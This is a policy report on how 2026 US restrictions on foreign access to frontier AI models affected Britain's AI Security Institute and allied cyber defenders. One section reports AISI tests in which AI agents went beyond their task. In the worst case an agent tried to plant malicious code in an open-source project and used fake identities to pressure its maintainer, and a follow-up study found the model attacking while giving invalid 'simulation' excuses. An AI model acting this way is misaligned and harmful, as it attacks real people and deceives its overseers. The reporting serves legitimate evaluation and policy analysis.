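Information about training helps testers decide what to test. If they know what share of the data dealt with software flaws or dangerous biology, they can guess what the model may have learned and write tests for it. A list of the topics the developer filtered out is a less precise guide.

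Testers also need to know how customers will use the model, including its standing instructions and the tools it can operate. This scaffolding can greatly affect how well the model performs. A tester with poor scaffolding may report that a model cannot do something that a customer gets it to do within days.

Developers can also share their internal test results. This may be no more than an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR, an American evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Full reports and transcripts would let outsiders check whether the company tested hard enough and whether it reported only results obtained with safeguards on. Such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

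### Getting a flaw fixed before launch

A finding protects the public only if the developer acts on it. The developer has to reproduce the flaw and change the model or its filters, and then the testers have to try again. The June dispute gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks to train a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report and test it with officials, even though its best product was offline, which gave it a strong reason to hurry. A similar flaw found in a one-week test would probably have remained at launch.

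AISI can recommend a change but cannot order one, so even with full access, the developer would still decide whether to launch. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

### What AISI's access has produced

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and gave it only to selected users. AISI was one of them, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the government's response. AISI's best-known finding of the year was that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any before it.

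Technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis put that finding in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* on 15 April 2026. They wrote that the new models could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, work that used to require rare expertise. According to Quinn, who reported on the letter for the technology site Digit, they also cited AISI's estimate that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months, faster than AISI had previously thought.

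This evaluation depended on early access. Without it, ministers would have had to rely solely on claims about the model's abilities from Anthropic, which was selling it. Because AISI had the model, ministers could warn British companies based on their own government's tests while access was still limited.

Evaluators also needed access to Fable 5 before release to test its safeguards in time for a fix. AISI and the other groups that tried found no universal jailbreak, though Anthropic's combined figure for the hours spent does not show how much AISI contributed. This testing still had value, although Amazon later found a narrower bypass, which shows that several capable teams can miss something another team finds.

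### The cyber tests of late July

AISI's most surprising result came from models that had already launched. Between 25 and 28 July, it tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs. Its blog post mentions one challenge, but its technical paper mentions two, according to the passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

In 10 of the runs, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) went beyond the test and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them in runs of Mythos 5. AISI also found unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

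In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people will install. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI called the episode the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

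AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Out-Law, a legal news service, points out that the institute also had not told the agents explicitly what they must not do online. Because of these conditions, the result is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

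For this testing, AISI needed unusual versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rather than early access. Both models had already launched in June, but according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. A customer using the public Fable 5 would have been subject to the filters that AISI had switched off.

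The number of runs also mattered. If each run had the same 10-in-122 chance of going wrong, a tester who did only ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual, and one who did 30 would have about an 8% chance. These figures are only illustrative because the true rate differed between models, but they show how a short test can miss fairly common behaviour.

### The follow-up study of Mythos 5

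AISI then tried to work out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test, observed what the model did, read its reasoning and asked it what the test allowed.

As in July, Mythos 5's reasoning often described the targets as simulated people who were part of the test, and gave invalid grounds for this. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people, which makes the attacks harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. The study found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

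Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Both lessons apply to any laboratory that tests models in simulated settings, including American ones.

The study came out on 23 October, almost three months after the incident. Work like this needs access to the same model and its reasoning long after launch. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that replication becomes impossible if the developer withdraws or replaces the version an evaluator tested.

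| AISI's work | Access before public release | What else it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation of Mythos Preview, April | Essential, because the public did not have the model | A place among the selected users |
| Testing Fable 5's safeguards, before 9 June | Essential if fixes were to precede the launch | A developer willing to act on the findings |
| Cyber tests, 25 to 28 July | Not needed | Disabled safeguards, internet access, many runs |
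| Follow-up study of Mythos 5, published in October | Not needed | Months of access to the model and its reasoning |

The July tests and the follow-up would therefore have gone ahead under a restriction that only delayed AISI's access, but not under one that ended it. Mythos 5 was never released to the public, so AISI could not wait for a public launch and then buy a subscription.

### What AISI lost in June and September

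AISI lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown of 12 June and could not regain it until the controls ended on 30 June at the earliest. It was running the model in the cyber tests again by 25 July, so the interruption lasted between 18 and 43 days.

Even the shorter figure is more than twice the week that outside testers had with earlier Claude models. The interruption also came in the middle of an evaluation. Testers who lose a model halfway through cannot rerun failed tests or check an odd result, and when the model returns they have to find out whether the developer has changed it. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier to Fable 5, so any earlier results on Fable's safeguards were partly out of date.

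In September, AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the later news of the White House request as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but the earlier and later reports probably concern the same model.

It is unclear whether AISI has tested Mythos 5.1 since the launch. If it had to wait until the White House changed its position, as reported on 11 October, it started at least 40 days behind the American organisations that received the model on 1 September.

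An institute that loses early access can also lose staff. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and pays less than the companies it tests. Its website lists "priority access to top models" among the attractions of the job. The MPs' report credits the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. If that cooperation became unreliable, AISI would probably find it harder to recruit, though a few weeks' interruption is unlikely to have driven many people away.

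### What the government and AISI's directors have said

The British government has been restrained in public. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld a model, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day. They warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They stressed that they were uncertain, but believed AI's abilities could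 outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

These passages, from The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), suggest that delays are becoming more harmful. If each model helps to build the next one faster, results from a six-month-old model are less useful to ministers for judging what is coming. However, none of the passages concerns access to models, and they do not show that the directors blame the American restrictions for any gap in their knowledge.

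According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded by asking developers to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Those countries would then benefit from AISI's access, but if that access stopped, any country that relied on AISI's tests would lose them at the same time as Britain.

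### Can AISI manage with substitutes?

For evaluators without access to a restricted model, the nearest substitute is its public version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so AISI could learn a good deal about Mythos from an ordinary Fable account. The public version is even the right one for testing safeguards, because it is the one most attackers will face. It is much worse for measuring ability. When Fable refuses a task, the tester cannot tell what Mythos would have done, and limits on how many questions a customer can ask may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Testers also get the public version only on launch day, when it is too late to delay the release. In June they could not use it at all, because the shutdown covered both models.

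Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it has undergone. A good card contains information that outsiders could never collect, including results from versions used only inside the company. But the company chooses the tests and decides what to report. Readers cannot rerun the tests, and they may not learn how hard the testers tried. System cards also draw on outside evaluations, so they become less informative if companies stop sharing models with AISI.

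CAISI's results would be better evidence, because CAISI is independent of the developers and can test a model before anyone else. If it quickly gave AISI its full results, methods and transcripts, Britain would lose much less from US-first access. A short summary would be far less useful, because AISI could not check whether a different method gave a different answer, or try the model on systems of particular concern to Britain. CAISI would also decide what to share, and it is part of the department that licenses exports. Some of its work may be classified. During the June dispute, the public learned of CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, and an ally would not want to receive CAISI's findings through a developer.

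Open-weight models have the opposite strengths. AISI can examine their internals, retrain them and keep them for years, and no foreign government can switch them off. They are excellent for developing new tests. But on cyber tasks, AISI found that recent open-weight models only matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If abilities double every four months, open-weight models are between one and nearly two doublings behind the closed models that ministers want to know about.

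In the follow-up study, researchers found the same general problem in models from several companies, so AISI might have discovered it by testing such stand-ins. But without access to Mythos 5, AISI could not have discovered that the problem was especially bad in that model.

Together, these substitutes would give AISI a reasonable picture of a model some weeks after its public launch. Of these, only full and prompt results from CAISI would have supported the April warning to businesses. No related public model had the same abilities as Mythos Preview, and an open-weight equivalent was still months away.

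### Foreign staff inside American safety teams

A citizenship rule also harms American safety teams by removing their foreign nationals, which the September request did not do. Under Lutnick's June order, a British researcher on a work visa could not lawfully use Fable 5, even if their job was to look for flaws in it.

The order kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from Mythos 5 for two weeks, while the company was trying to fix the flaw that had alarmed the government. Safety work requires constant use of the model, because people who train a classifier have to run attacks against it, see what gets through and train it again. Removing some of them slows the repair, and the company loses their knowledge of how the safeguards work.

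The order had the same effect on American evaluators with foreign staff. A non-profit in California could have kept its American testers and green-card holders, but it would have had to exclude a Canadian on a work visa. Splitting a team this way is awkward because testers share results, code and accounts. An evaluator that could not safely separate its staff might have stopped testing altogether, just as Anthropic stopped serving its American customers.

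The labour market for this work is small and international. AISI's staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the study of outside access had five authors, based in Britain, Belgium and the United States. For safety work inside the United States, a citizenship rule is clearly worse than a rule based on organisations, which would let a company keep such people working.

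It is hard to judge how much harm the exclusion did in June. Anthropic finished its new classifier by the end of the month, so the exclusion did not stop the work. A longer order would have done more harm, particularly if foreign researchers had started to look for jobs where a US government order could not shut them out of their own projects.

### Has anyone missed a danger?

No public evidence shows that a specific danger went unnoticed because AISI lacked access to a model. The known effects are lost time, interrupted work and less independent information for the British government.

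Evidence that a restriction caused testers to miss a danger would be hard to find. Reports do not include dangers that nobody has noticed, and AISI might have missed those that turn up later even with access. Someone would have to identify a flaw in the withheld model and show that AISI's tests would probably have caught it and that American testers did not.

The behaviour of Mythos 5 in July is the closest candidate, but it fits poorly. AISI discovered it seven weeks after the model's release, and had been without access for between 18 and 43 days of that time. It might have found the problem sooner without the interruption. But AISI had also worked with Anthropic's new models before the launch, and its account does not suggest that it saw this behaviour then. The discovery depended on a particular test with open internet access, which AISI might not have run earlier.

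For most of the June shutdown, the models were offline for almost everyone, so an undiscovered flaw had little chance to hurt anybody. In September, however, American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 while AISI was still waiting for it. Vetting those users limited the danger but did not remove it, because an agent can attack outsiders even during legitimate work, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests.

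## How do the limits affect allied organisations defending their own systems?

In September, American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 to search their own software for flaws, while organisations in allied countries had to use older or rival models. How much this matters depends on how soon attackers get a similar model and how far fixes made by American organisations also protect users abroad.

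### How a model that finds flaws helps a defender

Large programs contain flaws that an intruder can use to steal data or take over a machine. A defender can give the model a program's code and ask it to find them. The model lists possible flaws and can write a trial attack to show that a flaw is real. Someone then checks the report and writes a patch, which everyone who runs the program has to install.

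Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) states that about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also helped staff at one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

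The figures come from the company that sells the model, but reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, have checked some of the model's findings. They examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as high or critical severity. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved the rating.

Attackers can also use AI models to search for the same flaws. If the defender finds a flaw first, attackers can't exploit it once everyone has installed the patch. But the defender may learn of a flaw only after a break-in if an attacker finds it first. Early access to a model is therefore valuable mainly until attackers have a similar one.

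Publishing a patch also risks revealing the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new code. Security researchers therefore usually wait around 45 days after a patch appears before describing the flaw, so that users have time to update.

### Foreign members of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was mostly American at first. On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

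Anthropic did not publish the list of new members. The Financial Times reported that they were in countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The newspaper also named NATO and Samsung, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to Power Grids, Hospitals, and Water Systems*. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access in early June. That figure equals the old and new members combined, so it may include some that had been invited but had no working account.

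The June order cut these members off from Mythos 5 along with everyone else, but it did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that several companies told Bloomberg they still had that version, and that two of them, Cisco and the security firm Dragos, confirmed it on the record. Both are American, so their statements don't show whether foreign members also kept access.

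Foreign members lost fairly little in June if they also kept the older model, because Mythos 5 had been out for three days and the partners had made their reported discoveries with Mythos Preview. However, The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that European members, including NATO, lost access without notice, but did not say which version they had been using.

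By 14 July, Anthropic had told Reuters that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States. The first of these organisations therefore waited between 18 and 32 days after the order. Anthropic did not name them, and others were still waiting.

### British banks

Britain's large banks did not have access to Mythos when the order was issued. On 29 May, two weeks earlier, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model with British banks on a trial basis. He thought the delay was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", as quoted in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026).

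Little had changed by mid-July, after the controls ended. Seers reported for Reuters, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Her source was Harriet Rees, a technology executive at Starling Bank who advises the government on AI. The head of one of Britain's largest banks said big British lenders had no date for getting the model.

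This limit was based more on organisation than on citizenship. The June order probably lengthened the wait, but it cannot have caused the first two months.

In *UK banks blocked from cyber AI tool Mythos get offer*, Kleinman reported for the BBC at the start of June that OpenAI had offered nine of the banks an alternative, its own model for finding security flaws, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The nine included Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, while NatWest and Santander already had access under existing agreements. AISI had tested both companies' models and found "a similar level of performance". Anthropic believed that Mythos was a tier above, but unlike AISI, it had a commercial reason to think so.

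Japan accepted a similar offer from OpenAI for its financial institutions. Its finance minister still expected them to get Mythos too, according to the trade publication Cyber Daily. Having both can help defenders, since two models may find different flaws.

### ENISA's invitation

Several reports say that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access to Mythos in June. Heise attributed this to Bloomberg. The Next Web listed ENISA among the organisations cut off, but wrote in the same article that Anthropic had only been in talks about giving ENISA the model.

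The second version is better supported. The order interrupted an invitation, and ENISA probably never had a working account. Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An unnamed source told the Brussels news service Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms and a secure way for ENISA to use the model. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

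ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5 until September. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman announced on 10 September, 90 days after the order, that the agency was testing the model. ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

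The export controls account for only the first 18 of those 90 days. The other 72 passed after Commerce had lifted the controls, while Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government and negotiating with the EU. It is hard to say how much of the delay each of these caused. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the agency did have a strong model during the delay.

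### How soon do attackers catch up?

Open-weight models offer the best public measure of this, because an attacker can remove their safeguards and run them without being monitored. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and measured how far they lagged by comparing their release dates with those of older closed models that did about equally well.

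The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched a closed model five months older. The second test used simulated computer networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

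AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has run fewer tests of that kind. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, about half the cost with the closed models used for comparison.

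Open-weight models could take longer to catch up with Mythos. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-defended bank.

The wait could be shorter for some attackers. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A foreign intelligence service might also steal a closed model or get into someone's account. Heise mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos soon after its introduction.

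On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without adequate safeguards. That timeline is somewhat longer than the gap AISI measured, but it is one developer's prediction about its competitors.

### The defensive lead as arithmetic

The defensive lead is the time defenders have to find and fix flaws before attackers get a model of similar ability. What remains of it for a particular defender is:

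remaining lead = time until attackers have a comparable model − delay in the defender's access − time to find and install fixes

Counting starts when the developer first gives the model to selected users. AISI's gap of four to seven months makes the first term 120 to 210 days, at 30 days a month. The delay is 18 days for an organisation that lost access only during the June controls, and 90 days for one that waited as long as ENISA did.

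This section assumes that repairs take 60 days. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Researchers conventionally allow another 45 days for users to update, which brings the total to 59, but many organisations take longer. The assumption also leaves almost no time to search for flaws.

| Time until attackers catch up | No delay | 18-day delay | 90-day delay |
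|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | 60 days left | 42 days left | 30 days short |
| 7 months (210 days) | 150 days left | 132 days left | 60 days left |

An 18-day delay uses up between 12% and 30% of the lead that would otherwise remain, but the defender still finishes in time. A 90-day delay uses up 60% of the lead at best, and at worst attackers have a comparable model for a month before the fixes are in place. With a four-month gap, the lead disappears once the delay passes 60 days.

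The results depend heavily on how long repairs take. A power company that can install updates only during planned shutdowns might need 120 days. With a four-month gap, it would have no time to spare even if it got the model on the first day, and an 18-day delay would leave it exposed for 18 days. A short interruption is therefore riskiest for organisations that are slow to make repairs.

Access to an alternative model also changes the result, because the delay ends when the defender gets any model of similar ability. By mid-July, large British banks had waited about 14 weeks for Mythos, counting from early April. With a four-month gap, that wait would leave them more than five weeks short of time. A bank that started using GPT-5.5 Cyber at the beginning of June had waited about eight weeks and would finish with a few days to spare.

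The calculation treats the first term as fixed. If keeping a model from foreigners also kept it from attackers for longer, that term would grow, offsetting some of the loss to allied defenders. The 60 days also cover only a single round of repairs. Real defenders find flaws continuously and fix the worst first, so even a late start helps.

### Do American repairs protect everyone?

The best reason to think that allies lose little is that much of the world runs the same software. When Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox, a hospital in Lyon that installed the update got the same protection as one in Ohio, without needing access to the model. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website, and the maintainers patched it for everybody.

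For shared software, it therefore matters when the maker gets access to the model, not when the user does. A French hospital with its own Mythos account could look for flaws in its network equipment, but it would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix them. If the manufacturer is Cisco, which got early access to the model, the hospital loses very little from the American limit.

Keeping a model from foreign manufacturers can also harm Americans, millions of whom use Samsung phones. If Samsung gets a model three months late, its American customers wait longer for the security fixes that the model helps produce.

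The benefit also arrives slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 97, according to figures from its public dashboard that were posted to the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026), which raised the share with known patches from 6% to 12%. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

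Anthropic says that it probably misses some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. It also says that maintainers are overloaded and that some have asked it to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objected that Anthropic would not release details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, put the share of findings reported to maintainers at less than 10%.

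Because of these delays, foreigners get less protection from American discoveries than one would expect from the headline numbers. The delays also mean that giving more allied organisations the model would not speed up open-source repairs much unless those organisations also supplied people to check reports and write patches.

### What shared fixes leave out

Repairs made by Americans don't protect software used only in other countries. A bank's payment system, a national tax database or a hospital's patient records may run on code written for that one organisation. Only the code's owner, or a contractor with access, can search it for flaws. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, told the BBC that some code in British banking systems is "incredibly old", and that AI would be very useful for finding problems in it.

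The security of industrial systems depends on both the supplier and the operator. A water company may buy its control equipment from a supplier with thousands of customers, so a fix by the supplier helps them all. But the company's engineers decide how to connect the equipment to office computers and who can log in from home. An intruder can exploit a mistake in either decision even if every component is up to date.

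Anthropic's partners can also use the model for such local problems. It can help them simulate attacks on their own networks, detect intruders and rewrite old programs in safer languages. This work doesn't automatically benefit anyone else. For example, the bank that stopped the $1.5 million transfer protected its own customer but didn't help banks in other countries.

Owners of custom systems can repair them without waiting for a volunteer. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Access is more valuable to these owners because they can quickly fix the flaws they find, but the Claude Security result also shows that they can do useful work with a public model.

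American discoveries of security flaws can add to a foreign defender's workload. One release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Every customer has to test and install them, including those without access to Mythos.

### What defenders can do without the model

According to AISI, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical adviser on cyber defence, has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. Organisations can improve their basic security without AI. American limits can hinder their use of AI for defence, but a public model is enough to start with.

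Anthropic recommends controls set out by the NCSC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They include safer default settings, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping detailed records so that staff can spot an intruder. These controls reduce the damage from a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, though they do not give defenders more time to fix it.

Anthropic also advises organisations to test and install updates faster. Cutting the repair time from 60 days to 42 days would fully offset an 18-day delay in access. Faster repairs could not fully offset a 90-day delay, because the whole repair takes only 60 days.

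Rees suggested that British banks also build relationships with AI companies outside the United States. OpenAI's offer helped the banks in June, but a limit on all American developers would cut them off from both products at once. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6.

### Did the June cut-off cause any documented harm?

Nobody has publicly linked a successful attack on an allied organisation to the June cut-off. The documented effects are lost time and, in ENISA's case, a postponed start. The 18-day cut-off was probably too short to cause much damage, especially if foreign members of Glasswing could still use Mythos Preview.

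On 22 April, a group of major financial firms convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared" for the risks from models like Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This was the industry's judgement of itself, and five weeks later Bailey complained that the banks could not check their systems with Mythos.

The absence of a known victim is only moderate evidence that no harm occurred. Banks and utilities often keep break-ins quiet, and they may never learn how an intruder got in. An attacker in 2027 could exploit a flaw that a bank would have fixed if it had started earlier, and investigators would have little reason to trace the attack back to a delay in 2026.

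## What is the case for keeping new models from allies?

The known harm to allies from the 2026 limits is mostly lost time, so defenders of the limits need only show that Americans, or people everywhere, are safer when an ally waits. Five arguments might show this. A senior official made the first to Politico. The other four are reconstructions rather than quotations, though officials' remarks and actions point towards some of them.

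### Securing American systems first

The official said the White House wanted the US to review new models first "because they're American companies", Stan reported. The aim was to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners.

Anyone who gets a new model before American agencies and utilities have patched their systems could use it to break in. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. By comparison, waiting a few weeks does an ally little harm. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office made the September request, expressed similar priorities a week after Politico's story, when he urged closer work with industry to counter China and secure critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026,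 *National cyber director*).

Giving American defenders the model first is a weak reason to make Britain wait, because they can patch their systems while AISI tests it. A delay protects them only if AISI's access makes an attack on American systems more likely, either because the model leaks or because Britain misuses it. Allies do spy on each other, but an official who feared British spying would want much more than a few weeks' delay.

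Allied access can also make Americans safer, since AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Matthew Ferren, who used to work on military cyber strategy at the Defense Department, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the June restrictions undermined American cybersecurity. Chatham House similarly argues that shutting out allied institutes does nothing to prepare America for a worldwide crisis, such as a financial crash, and weakens the evidence on how to handle one. These points only partly answer the official's argument, because an extra month to patch hospital software could still help a little.

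The need to secure American systems first justifies a delay only until those systems are patched. But the official described the policy as applying to every new frontier model, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5. At that pace, an ally that waited 30 days for each model would be without the latest one 36% of the time, and an ally that waited 60 days would be without it 71% of the time.

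The administration's reversal in October, which The Straits Times reported, also counts against the argument. American systems still needed patching then, so officials had presumably decided that making Britain wait did too little good or too much harm.

The official's remark about American companies can also be read as a claim about sovereignty. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). A country can reasonably want its own agencies to make the final decisions about its companies' products, but AISI has never had that power, because its access depends on the developers' goodwill.

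### More holders, more leaks

Every organisation that gets a model has staff whom a spy could bribe and accounts that a hacker could steal. In June, officials feared that the models would reach hostile military intelligence services. Evaluators are attractive targets because they often have a version without safeguards and because they produce sensitive findings, such as working jailbreaks. Nobody can recall a jailbreak once it has spread, although a developer can close a stolen account.

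Some simple arithmetic shows when this argument is strongest. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1%. If one agency already has the model, adding AISI roughly doubles the risk, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If 200 organisations already have it, adding AISI raises the risk from 18.1% to 18.2%. The argument is therefore strongest before release, when very few outsiders have the model.

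Some organisations with access to a model are more likely to leak it than others. A foreign intelligence service would probably try harder to get into AISI than into a water company, but AISI is probably better guarded. To justify making AISI wait for Mythos 5.1 while American organisations used it, officials would have to think AISI was much more likely to leak the model than those organisations were.

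The risk of leaks is also a reason to limit American holders, and the administration has done so. Its June request limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the government now approves the partners in Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this. If officials can vet each organisation, they can keep the number of holders small without asking about anyone's citizenship.

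US-first access is only meant to delay the spread of valuable technology. Chatham House objects that tighter restrictions will not fully stop that spread, which is probably true but is a weak argument against a policy of delay.

### The risk from allied tests

This is the only one of these arguments based on a documented incident, AISI's cyber tests in July. A defender of the limits could say that a foreign institute let an American model attack outsiders, and that American regulators have no authority to inspect the institute's laboratory. The agent tried to plant malicious code, and if it had succeeded, Americans might have been among the victims.

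But the incident had more to do with how AISI set up the tests than with the testers being British, and an American laboratory could make the same mistakes.

A short delay would not have prevented most of the unsanctioned actions either. Nearly all of them occurred in runs of Mythos 5, and a 30-day hold from that model's launch would have ended on 9 July, 16 days before the tests began.

The incident is a good reason to set conditions for dangerous tests, wherever they take place. A developer could require a sealed network and prompt reports of anything unusual, and cut off a tester who broke the rules. It could do this without help from American regulators, because the model runs on servers it controls. Stopping such tests altogether would have a downside too, since this one revealed behaviour that AISI then studied for months.

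### Exemptions for one ally

If Britain gets an exemption, Canada and Japan will ask for one too. Each refusal causes offence, and each new exemption gives another country access to the models. In June, officials indicated that any relaxation was more likely to apply worldwide than only to allies such as Britain, according to Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They may have wanted to avoid such requests from other allies, or they may simply have found a single decision for everyone easier.

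Chatham House has a similar concern about the "trusted partners" scheme that governments discussed at the G7. It expects a scheme limited to certain countries to increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access.

Officials could answer such demands by publishing a criterion for access, such as a record of useful pre-release tests. Ordinary export rules already treat countries differently. Giving every allied evaluator access would add few holders. If the five national institutes, the EU AI Office and ENISA joined 200 existing holders, the chance of a leak in the earlier illustration would rise from 18.1% to 18.7%.

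The precedent matters more for companies, because if British banks get a model, thousands of banks in other allied countries can make the same request. The argument is therefore stronger against wide commercial access than against allied testing.

### Access as leverage

Allies want these models, so the United States could ask for something in return, such as help with enforcing its controls on AI chips. Chatham House observes that most countries depend on some American technology, that allies will compete for access to powerful models, and that the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships. Using access as leverage could even justify a long exclusion, because threatening a delay of only a few weeks would have little effect in a major negotiation.

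Bargaining over access would make the security arguments harder to believe. If a model is too dangerous for AISI to test, a trade concession does not make it safer. An ally that has seen Washington exchange access for something else has reason to doubt the next limit officials justify on security grounds.

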